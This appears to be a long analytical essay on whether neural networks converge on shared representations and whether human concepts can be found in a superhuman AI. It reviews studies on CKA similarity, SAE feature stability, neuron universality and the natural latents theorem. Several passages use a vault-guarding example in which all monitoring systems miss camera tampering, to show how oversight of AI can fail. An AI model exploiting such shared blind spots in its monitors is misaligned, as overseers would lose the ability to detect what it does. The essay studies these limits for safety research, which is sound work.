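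Huh and colleagues note that researchers' preferences may explain some of the convergence. Developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs also succeed partly because they run well on available chips, which further reduces the variety of models. If these influences explain much of the similarity between models, the similarity is evidence more about one research community's choices than about what any capable mind must represent.

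### Untrained networks

Comparing untrained networks can help show how much similarity comes from design. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Versions of the models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, while the trained models averaged 0.612. Neighbour overlap, which is less prone to inflation in wide models, was also higher for the untrained networks (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435).

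An untrained transformer's design still determines how it mixes the words of a prompt. Two prompts that are similar in length or share many words are therefore likely to produce similar activations in any such network. Shuffling the pairs of inputs, as Gröger and colleagues do, can't correct for this, because it removes the similarity due to design along with the similarity due to learning. Shi and colleagues similarly note that two models may agree partly because both respond to a caption's length.

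Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models away from a common starting point, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. They also cite experiments in which Zeyu Li and others found that overlap in datasets and tasks causes similarity. The comparison with untrained networks shows that a high similarity score is not, by itself, evidence that models have learned the same things, but it doesn't show that trained models share only what remains from before training. A single score doesn't reveal which features networks share. Two untrained networks might score high because both encode the length of every prompt, while two trained ones score lower but share something more useful, such as the prompt's subject.

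Usama and Chang also found that the similarity varies by layer. The average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. Models that process a problem similarly at first may therefore process it quite differently later. This fits the view that much of the similarity comes from the inputs and the architecture, but it would also fit models that share a representation of the problem and compute their answers differently.

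### Data from instruments

A better test of step 2 would use models that learn from measurements or physical calculations. A philosophical objection is that even these data reflect human theories and interests, because people use them to decide which instruments to build, which wavelengths to detect and where to point the instruments. Combining satellite images, medical scans and protein structures gives a broader record, but still only of what people chose to measure. Convergence on such data might reveal only the part of the world that human science has already organised.

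Although people choose what to measure, they don't determine the results. In 1964, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found a persistent noise in a radio antenna that they couldn't explain. It was radiation left over from the early universe, which nobody had designed the antenna to find. Instrument data can contradict human expectations in a way that captions seldom do, so agreement between models of such data is better evidence that the world is the cause. People's choice of what to measure still limits this conclusion. Models that agree about what telescopes have recorded may not agree about things that no instrument detects, and a superhuman system might build its own instruments.

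Astronomers have begun running such tests. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues compared models using images and spectra from the James Webb Space Telescope and three large sky surveys, and found that neighbour overlap generally rose with the models' capacity. In a later paper with the same title, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose measuring convergence against the physical parameters astronomers use to describe galaxies. This is valuable because it would test whether models agree with known facts about the galaxies, as well as with one another.

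### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

The broadest test so far, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compared 59 models from chemistry and biology. Some take molecules as input in the form of character strings, some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others take the sequences or structures of proteins. Many are interatomic potentials, which learn from quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. People choose the materials and the approximations used in the calculations, but the energies and forces don't depend on how anyone describes the materials.

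Models that read strings and models that read atomic positions represented small molecules in similar ways, with higher similarity than Huh and colleagues had found between any vision and language models. This is roughly what the PMI result would suggest, because the molecules in that dataset were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the bonds recorded in a string already contained most of the information in the atomic positions. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were nearly twice as similar to each other as the two kinds of small-molecule models were.

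On inorganic materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best performer, a large model called UMA Medium. Weak models differed from UMA and from one another. Huh and colleagues reported a similar trend for vision models, but human descriptions play a much smaller part in materials modeling.

Shared training data can explain some of the trend. The test materials came from OMat24, a dataset also used to train UMA, so a model trained on OMat24 has an advantage on the test and is also likely to resemble UMA. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, two models with different architectures but the same training data were more alike than two with the same architecture but different data. However, the trend also appeared within families whose members had all learned from the same data,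 which overlap in data can't explain. The trend within families also needs checking, because the scores lack the correction for model size that changed some of the trends between vision and language models.

Accurate models didn't always have similar representations. The MACE-OFF models predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented the molecules differently from the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that they learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and note that a more typical model did better on a broader test.

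When the researchers gave the models large, complex molecules unlike the materials that most had learned from, nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained nearly identical information. The models now grouped by architecture, and training data mattered less. Their representations were more alike in overall arrangement than on familiar materials, but agreed less about which inputs were close neighbours. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto representations that lacked important chemical information.

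Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, reached a partly conflicting result. They compared how seven potentials represent about 283,000 individual atoms. Because each model has its own coordinates, they described every atom in each model by its similarity to the same 100 reference atoms. In this common space, all seven models grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, with the halogens together and in order from fluorine to iodine. An untrained network showed no such pattern.

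This is some of the best evidence for step 2, because "halogen" is a human concept and the models learned something like it from energies and forces. It is also compatible with Usama and Chang's finding about untrained networks, since such networks can be very similar to one another without containing known chemical structure. Usama and Chang measured that similarity, whereas Li and Walsh looked for chemical structure inside one untrained network.

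The seven models' representations were much less alike at a finer scale. Every pair had a neighbour score below 0.38. Li and Walsh calculate this score by dividing the number of neighbours on both models' lists by the number on either list, so two models shared at most about 55 per cent of an atom's neighbours. The models also represented a complex oxide in largely similar ways, but not the difference between two crystal forms of titanium dioxide.

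The findings conflict directly on a family of models called Orb-v3. Edamadaka and colleagues found that its "conservative" versions, which derive forces from the predicted energy, were strongly similar to MACE and other equivariant models. An equivariant model's design guarantees that rotating a crystal rotates the predicted forces with it. Li and Walsh found almost no neighbour overlap between Orb-v3 and the equivariant models. When they rotated a crystal, Orb-v3's representations changed, although the material had not.

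The two teams measured different things. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged the representations of all the atoms in a structure, which can hide differences between models on single atoms. Li and Walsh converted the representations to reference atoms, which lowered neighbour overlap compared with the original representations. These differences may not fully explain the conflicting results, because when Li and Walsh averaged over the atoms of the oxide, the conservative Orb-v3 model still resembled the largest MACE model less than the other Orb-v3 version did. Edamadaka and colleagues found the reverse. The oxide is only one material, and nobody has yet settled the question by applying both methods to the same models and structures.

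Li and Walsh nevertheless read their results as support for convergence. Kakar does the same in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, the university's announcement of the published version. The evidence supports that reading for broad chemical categories, but not for the surroundings of individual atoms or for inputs far from the training data.

### Agreement through shared ignorance

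Two models can agree more when both have learned less. Suppose two models detect only how many atoms a molecule contains. Both place all the ten-atom molecules together and the fifty-atom molecules far away, so they agree almost perfectly, although neither represents the molecules' shapes. If each then learns something different about shape, both become more accurate and less alike. They may become alike again if both learn everything about shape that affects the energy. Similarity can therefore fall and then rise as models improve, so a high score could mean either that both models have learned little or that both have learned everything relevant.

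Language models show a similar effect. Usama and Chang sorted their problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems. Shared answers don't explain this, because pairs of models were more similar when they gave different answers than when they gave the same one.

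Usama and Chang suggest that models are more similar on problems they can't solve because their attention spreads over the whole prompt, so each model computes something close to an average of the words. On problems a model can solve, they suggest, its attention concentrates on particular words, which differ from model to model. They found that attention was more diffuse on harder problems in the six models they checked, but they didn't test whether this caused the similarity.

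Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. On commonsense problems, the difference between easy and hard was negligible. Usama and Chang suggested, after seeing the results, that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. If they are right, mathematics fits Huh and colleagues' argument about tasks, and the other subjects don't because they allow many ways to reach a correct answer.

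A gap shared by all the models would be dangerous in supervision. The owners of the diamond might install several guarding systems and trust the result when all of them represent the scene in the same way. If none of the systems has a variable for tampering with the camera, they will all represent the diamond as safe, and adding more systems with the same gap won't help. Usama and Chang likewise warn against safety arguments that treat convergence as a sign of truth, since models may share their failures.

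Edamadaka and colleagues apply a stricter standard: similarity counts in a model's favour only if the model and those it resembles also perform well on the same kind of input. Chemists can apply this standard because they can calculate or measure a molecule's energy. Supervisors of a superhuman system could do the same where the results of its decisions eventually become visible. Where people can't check the answers even afterwards, supervisors couldn't tell by comparing models whether the models agree because they are right or because they lack the same knowledge.

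## From similar geometry to shared concepts

Step 3 requires two models to share individual features, but they may not, even if they resemble each other because both have learned about the world. Researchers have tested this step by trying to match features from separate training runs, and the fraction they can match depends heavily on what they count as a feature.

### Why similar geometry isn't enough

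Although the animals and vehicles were swapped between the two earlier toy models, the fruit lay at the end of the line in both, so they shared one feature: a single cut-off that separated fruit from everything else. With a fourth group, two models can have all the same nearest neighbours and share no features.

| Positions on the line | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | dog, wolf | car, van |
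| 10 and 11 | car, van | chair, stool |
| 20 and 21 | apple, pear | dog, wolf |
| 30 and 31 | chair, stool | apple, pear |

In the first model, a cut-off can separate the animals from the rest, the furniture from the rest, or the animals and vehicles from the fruit and furniture. In the second, it can separate the vehicles from the rest, the fruit from the rest, or the vehicles and furniture from the animals and fruit. None of the first model's divisions is possible in the second, even with a cut-off between the two members of a pair.

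Two models can also have all the same features but no nearest neighbours in common. Suppose both have one unit that distinguishes dogs from cars and another that distinguishes indoor from outdoor pictures. In the first model, the dog/car unit is either 0 or 10 and the indoor/outdoor unit is either 0 or 1. The second model swaps these ranges. The nearest neighbour of an indoor dog is then an outdoor dog in the first model and an indoor car in the second. A probe could still read both properties from either model.

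Rotation creates a different problem. If one model's two units record an animal's size and tameness, another model's units might record (size + tameness)/√2 and (size − tameness)/√2. The distances between animals are the same in both models, and both have a direction for size, but no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers should specify which changes to a representation they regard as mere changes of description. A probe can still work after any reversible linear change, including a stretch, because its weights can be adjusted to compensate. Rotations preserve distances, but stretches don't. Even a rotation can break a match between single units, so counting matched units can miss features that two models share.

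### The universality claim

The evidence for universality was mixed from the start. When Li and colleagues paired units across image classifiers in 2015, the best pairs in the first layer had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, although the networks were almost equally accurate.

Li and colleagues suggested that some units lack a partner because networks divide the same variation among their units differently. One network might use six units to represent the variation among human faces where another uses five. The sixth unit then has no counterpart, although both networks represent faces equally well. They found evidence for this in groups of units that covered the same small subspace in different networks, but along different axes.

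If universality holds in general, as Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020, researchers could build a catalogue of features and use it to interpret each new model. A supervisor could also expect a concept found in today's models to reappear in their successors. If universality fails, people would have to start again with every model.

### Stitching networks together

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another with a simple new layer, and train only that layer. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced a version of the method in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it further in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), keeping the connecting layer too simple to do much of the task itself. They found they could join different networks with little loss of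 performance.

That result shows that the late layers can use the information they receive, but not how many features match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) also found that good performance can be misleading. They stitched small image classifiers together and got high accuracy even when the sending layer came much later in its own network than the receiving layer did in the other. They suspect that the connecting layer had found a representation that differed from the receiver's usual input but led to similar results.

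### Matching single neurons

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for units common to several vision models. They ran 1,600 generated images through the models and paired two units if each was among the other's five closest matches. Several of the matched units could respond to the same thing, such as edges or faces.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured what share of neurons match. They compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the others, across 100 million pieces of text. With so many candidates, some correlation will arise by chance, so they subtracted the highest correlation with randomly rotated neurons:

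*excess correlation = average over the other models of (highest correlation − highest correlation after rotation)*

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5, but acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2. They deliberately chose favourable conditions, so models with different designs or data might share even fewer.

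The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. One responded to medical text, and another when the previous piece of text contained a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing them significantly increased the model's prediction errors, and that more than 80 per cent of them remained universal at later stages of training.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that larger models have a smaller share of matching neurons, the opposite of what one might expect if models converge feature by feature. They compared models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for vision, and counted pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. The number of pairs grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of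 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about ten times as many matched ones, but their share would fall to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks produced few matches and no consistent trend.

Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most important features each get a neuron mostly to themselves, and these neurons recur across models. The other features share neurons, in mixtures that differ from model to model. As models grow, more features get their own neuron, but the number of features that share neurons grows faster.

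As this account predicts, the measured selectivity of matched neurons increases with scale. In one test, Dravid and colleagues used a single matched neuron from a language model to pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on a measure where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection.

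The falling share of matched neurons therefore doesn't show that larger models have fewer features in common. Two models could represent the same features but mix them differently, as in the example of size and tameness. To find out whether models share features, researchers need a way to separate the mixtures.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of learned directions:

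*f(x) ≈ b + z₁(x)d₁ + z₂(x)d₂ + …*

Each *d* is a direction, each *z* is its strength for the input *x*, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few directions contribute to each input. Researchers treat each direction as a feature. If these were the model's true features, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them again.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that many don't reappear. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Each SAE feature has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if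 both directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 that they are perpendicular.)

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. In a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words.

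Both SAEs were trained on the same model's activations, so the mismatch comes from the SAEs and not from any difference between models. If two SAEs trained on one model share fewer than half of their features, a similar mismatch between SAEs trained on two different models wouldn't show that the models differ.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined the disagreement more closely in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable, and on average a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other SAEs. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions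 that write features back. They also used a different model and smaller SAEs.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Both teams' main results come from SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features for each input. In an older type, which penalises the total strength of the active features, 81 per cent of features were stable and almost none were unstable. But it accounted for only 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, while the main type accounted for 89 per cent with a similar number of active features.

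The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every SAE, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and different SAEs learned different pairs. Li and colleagues had seen the same pattern a decade earlier in the units of image classifiers. The artificial example shows that shared subspaces can produce unstable features, but not that they explain every unstable feature in a real model.

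Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features tended to respond to rare surface patterns such as word fragments. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so stability depends on something the model has learned.

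### Do matched features do the same thing?

Two features can point in the same direction and still respond to different inputs. Matching their directions may therefore overstate how much they have in common. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by removing features from two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a feature found by one SAE, recorded the change *δ* in the model's output, and then separately removed the matching feature from a second SAE and recorded the change *δ′*. The pair passed if

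*Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25*

where the sums run over a set of test images. A second change in the same direction as the first but half the size would just pass.

Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs whose directions stayed random. Each comparison was again within a single model, but the results show that learned features can have reproducible effects.

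Such interventions bear on a broader argument by Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, that good performance can hide a badly organised representation. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to fracture a concept into several redundant pieces, which then become entangled with pieces of unrelated concepts. A network could, for example, recognise dogs with one mechanism indoors and another outdoors, and use the outdoor mechanism to detect sheep as well. It might give the same answers as a network with a single, separate "dog" feature until somebody tried to change or remove the concept. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states more formally that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ under intervention.

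Under Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis, bigger models don't necessarily have better representations. Dravid and colleagues' results fit this only partly. The growing majority of mixed neurons looks like entanglement, but the matched neurons become cleaner with scale. Fracture would be a more serious problem for a supervisor than entanglement, because a probe trained on indoor dogs might find only one piece of a dog concept that is split up.

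### Translating without paired examples

If two models organise meaning in the same way, we should be able to translate between their representations without knowing which ones correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text-embedding models, which turn each passage into a single vector and place passages with similar meanings close together. They trained a translator on a million vectors from each of two models, using different texts for each model. It learned to produce vectors that another network couldn't distinguish from the second model's real ones, to recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages.

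To test the translator, they translated a passage's vector and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates in the second model was the same passage. For models built on different underlying networks, the translator was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Untranslated vectors were almost never right, and neither was a standard matching method, even though it was given the candidates in advance. For models built on the same underlying network, untranslated vectors were already right at least 99 per cent of the time, so the translator's success on those pairs is little evidence of its quality.

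This is the strongest evidence that separately trained models can share detailed structure, but the conditions were favourable because all the models processed text and served the same purpose. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, accuracy between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. With CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. Training was also unstable enough that Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

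Unpaired matching between vision and language is harder still. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged each model's representations of a category, such as "cat", and searched for the pairing between a vision model's categories and a language model's that best preserved the similarities among categories. They tested 33 vision models and 27 language models. The matching worked for some sets of categories but not others, and they developed a method for selecting sets on which it was likely to succeed.

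Successful translation still doesn't show that two models have matching features. Jha and colleagues' translator is a nonlinear network, so a property that a simple probe can read in one model could become much harder to read in the other. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) measured translation and concept matching separately, using SAEs trained jointly on pairs of vision models. SAEs trained for translation scored 0.73 on translation but only 0.22 on concept matching. Those trained for concept matching scored 0.60 on concept matching and 0.14 on translation.

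None of their methods produced matching concepts without paired images. This doesn't directly contradict Jha and colleagues, who used different models and a different training method, but it suggests that their success may not generalise. Pairing one image in a hundred raised the scores to 0.73 for translation and 0.80 for concepts. When these scores were high, people shown images that strongly activated a concept in one model were also better at picking out its counterpart in another. The two models can evidently support a common set of concepts. However, the training rewarded the SAEs for agreeing, so the result doesn't show that researchers would find the same features if they examined each model separately.

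### Features that people can name

Lists of shared features can make universality look stronger than it is, because researchers notice and report the features they can name. Edge and curve detectors are easy to recognise, and they are an efficient way to describe almost any photograph. Finding them in many models is weak evidence that the models share a concept such as "dog", and even weaker evidence that they share one such as "tampering".

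Gurnee and colleagues matched every neuron before interpreting any of them, which avoids part of this problem and is one reason to trust their low figures more than a collection of striking examples. Even then, a plausible name doesn't show that a model has learned the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues found that automatic methods could give convincing descriptions to features from the GPT-2 with random weights. Li tried to check whether matched features keep the same name from one SAE to the next, but the available object labels covered too few features to tell.

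Even a name that seems right may not match what a model's internal state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to the evidence for convergence. Suppose an internal state activates when a dog is present, but also when a horse is present in poor light. The state might represent "dog" and sometimes activate in error, or it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Correlations alone can't show which is true.

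Finding the same state in a second model doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since both models may share it. Two systems guarding the vault could have perfectly matched features that both track the camera image rather than the diamond.

Landau and Keren draw on theories that tie what a state represents to its function, including how later parts of the system use it. On this view, researchers would need to trace what a feature does, as well as what activates it. Li's removal test partly does this, though two features with the same effect could still share the same ambiguity. A supervisor needs to know what a feature tracks when the camera image doesn't match the diamond's actual state, but doesn't need a complete theory of representation.

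### How many features are common

The evidence doesn't support a single percentage for how many features different models share. For individual neurons, the best figure is 1 to 4 per cent, even between models that differ only in their random seed. This probably understates how many features they share, because models can share a direction in activation space without sharing a neuron.

A reasonable estimate is that a third to a half of SAE features reappear reliably when researchers repeat the analysis on the same model, and up to four-fifths do with SAEs that capture less of the model's activity. These figures measure reproducibility within one model, so they don't show how many features different models share. Jha and colleagues' translations and Dhimoila and colleagues' joint SAEs suggest that the overlap between models is substantial, but neither provides a count of shared features.

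The features that reappear tend to be the ones that are active more often, and they account for most of a model's predictions. Step 3 is therefore plausible for common concepts such as "medical text" or "JavaScript". It is much less certain for concepts that rarely apply, such as "the camera has been tampered with". A supervisor would have to look for such a concept in the particular model and test it on cases where it differs from its closest substitutes.

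## When one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

The comparisons so far have been between artificial networks. Step 4 is the claim that human concepts are among those that capable predictors converge on. Its main theoretical support is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis and a theorem about when one agent's concept must be a function of another's. The proof is sound, but the theorem's conditions fail in some of the cases that matter most for supervision.

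### Three claims in one hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system captures whatever is relevant far away. In Wentworth's example, an experimenter can make a sled's speed consistent by controlling about a dozen variables out of billions. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are people's everyday concepts, which is the strong form of step 4. The third, convergence, is that many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

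Abstractability could be true without the other two claims, because the world might have many good summaries, and people might use some while an AI uses others. The success of the natural sciences is good evidence for abstractability. But a commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that the social sciences are an exception, and that concepts such as human values are more like what the social sciences study than like sleds.

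The theorem is relevant to convergence. It assumes that a suitable summary exists and shows what follows for any other mind that models the same things.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who model the same two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*. Each agent explains the parts with a latent, a variable it infers rather than observes directly. Here, one agent can be a person and the other an AI. When can the person be sure that their latent is a function of the AI's, so that anyone who knew the AI's latent could in principle work out the person's?

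The answer depends on two properties. A latent *Λ* mediates between the parts if it explains all the dependence between them. For someone who knows *Λ*, learning *X₁* gives no further help in predicting *X₂*:

*P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)*

A latent is redundant if either part is enough to determine it, which means that there are functions *f₁* and *f₂* such that

*Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)*

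A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be the exact states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Temperature is redundant because measuring either chunk gives the temperature of both. It also mediates because, once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other.

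A variable can have one property without the other. A complete list of the molecules in both chunks mediates but isn't redundant, because neither chunk alone determines it. Whether the chunks are hotter than 20 °C is redundant but doesn't mediate, because someone who knows only this can still learn more about the second chunk by finding that the first is at 80 °C.

Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two witnesses report the result of a fair coin toss, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of error. The result mediates between the reports, but neither report alone makes it certain. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the result is certain, falls from 1 bit before any report to about 0.29 bits after one, so the result is only a rough natural latent. Most everyday concepts are probably approximate in this way, so it matters that the theorem tolerates some error.

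### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that the person and the AI give the same probability to every combination of *X₁* and *X₂*, and that each one's latent mediates between these parts. Under these assumptions, the person can guarantee that their latent is a function of any mediating latent the AI might use if and only if the person's latent is also redundant, and therefore natural.

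Redundancy is enough to make the person's latent a function of the AI's latent. For any fixed value of the AI's latent, *X₁* and *X₂* are independent, so *f₁(X₁)* and *f₂(X₂)* are independent too. But both compute the person's latent, so they are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if they don't vary, so the person's latent has a single value for each value of the AI's latent.

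Redundancy is also necessary. The AI could use *X₁* itself as its latent, since someone who already knows *X₁* can learn nothing more about *X₂* from *X₁*. The guarantee has to cover this choice, so the person's latent must be a function of *X₁*. The AI could also use *X₂*, so the person's latent must be a function of *X₂* too.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem limits the uncertainty that remains about the person's latent, once the AI's is known, to the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether most flips were heads), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

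The bias mediates exactly because the two batches are independent given the bias. The first batch's median is only approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it but the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. This figure is plausible because 1,000 flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6 per cent of the time.

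The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The proof actually supports a bound half as large. Once the bias is known, the second batch adds no information about the first median, so the uncertainty given the bias can't exceed the uncertainty given the second batch alone, which is 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits, because the exact bias is more informative than an estimate from 1,000 flips.

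### What the guarantee covers

Suppose a person has only the concept "mostly heads", while an AI tracks the coin's exact bias. The AI's variable determines the person's concept, apart from the small error, but not the reverse, because "mostly heads" fits a bias of 0.6 as well as one of 0.9. The retention claim therefore holds for this coin, but the coverage claim fails.

The person's concept in this example doesn't mediate, so it isn't a natural latent. It is still a function of the AI's latent, because the proof requires only that the AI's latent mediates and the person's is redundant. Theorems about natural latents therefore apply slightly more widely than their name implies, and a crude human concept can be translated into a far more detailed model.

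For coverage, the person's concept must mediate. The same proof then works with the roles reversed, so every redundant variable in the AI's model is a function of the person's concept. If both agents have natural latents over the same parts, each latent determines the other. But this applies only to what can be learned from either part alone. An AI that shares the concept of temperature may also know the path of every molecule in the first chunk, and the theorem doesn't require people to have concepts for those paths.

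### When the person and the AI disagree about the data

The premise that both agents assign the same probabilities is the hardest to satisfy when one of them is superhuman. Suppose a computer program uses one of about four billion seeds to produce two runs of 1,000 digits, and no two seeds produce the same first run or the same second run. A person who doesn't know about the program sees two unrelated strings of random digits. For that person, a trivial natural latent, such as a constant, is enough because there is no dependence to explain. An AI that knows the program can recover the seed from either run, and the seed accounts for all the dependence between the runs, so the seed is a natural latent for the AI.

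The person and the AI have different natural latents over the same two parts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes they agree on the probabilities. After seeing the first run, the AI predicts the second with certainty, while the person gives it a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Coverage fails because the AI's most important variable has no counterpart among the person's concepts.

An AI may also fail to retain a human concept because it disagrees with the beliefs behind it. Suppose a gambler believes that luck varies from night to night, and that either a few early spins of a roulette wheel or a few late ones are enough to reveal it. In the gambler's model, "lucky tonight" is a natural latent. An AI that knows the spins are independent needs no such variable to predict them. It might still represent luck as something gamblers believe in, but only if it models gamblers. Losing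 this concept does no harm because it is mistaken. Losing a mostly sound concept that includes a mistaken belief about how things are related would be more of a problem, since supervisors might rely on it.

Wentworth and Lorell partly address this difficulty by requiring agreement only about *X₁* and *X₂*, not about everything the agents observe. People could choose parts of the world that they understand well. Better prediction alone doesn't break the guarantee. Suppose an AI forecasts rain almost perfectly, while a person knows only that it rains on 30 per cent of days. The two can still agree about how often, over many days, the roof and the street are wet together, so "it rained" can be a natural latent for both.

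In the digits example, the person and the AI would agree about the share of sevens in each run, which is close to a tenth whatever the seed. But that share is practically unrelated to the seed, so there is no shared concept to translate. Restricting the observables restores agreement by leaving out exactly what the AI knows and the person doesn't. This is a reasonable way to defend the claim that the AI retains familiar concepts, but it can't support the claim that human concepts cover everything the AI represents.

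The diamond in the vault shows that even retention can fail. Let *X₁* be the camera footage and *X₂* the result of opening the vault and inspecting the diamond by hand. If the owners assume that the footage is always accurate, "the diamond is there" is redundant in their model. Suppose a thief takes the diamond on 1 per cent of nights and always fakes the footage. An AI that knows this disagrees with the owners about how often the vault is empty when the footage shows the diamond. If the owners learn about the thefts, they agree with the AI, but "the diamond is there" is no longer redundant, because the footage doesn't determine whether it is true.

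The theorem's tolerance for error doesn't help, because for rare events a small error in bits can mean that the concept is missing altogether. The footage leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, which is about as small as the error in the coin example. The median of the coin flips carried a full bit of information, but a theft is so rare that 0.08 bits is all the uncertainty there was to begin with. The bound therefore allows the AI's latent to carry no information about whether the diamond is there.

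The owners could do better by choosing other parts, such as separate inspections by two people who can't be fooled. Either inspection alone would show whether the diamond is there, so any AI latent that explains why the inspections agree must also determine whether it is there. The guarantee is useful when each observation would reveal the truth on its own and the AI has to model both. It helps least with things that people can't check even once.

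### A function can be impossible to use

If all the conditions hold, the person's concept is a function of the AI's latent, but that function may be far too complicated to use. A probe needs a simple function, usually a linear one. The proof allows the AI to use the raw data *X₁* as its latent, so if *X₁* is a photograph, the theorem may guarantee only that "dog" is a function of the pixels, which is true of any system that stores the photograph.

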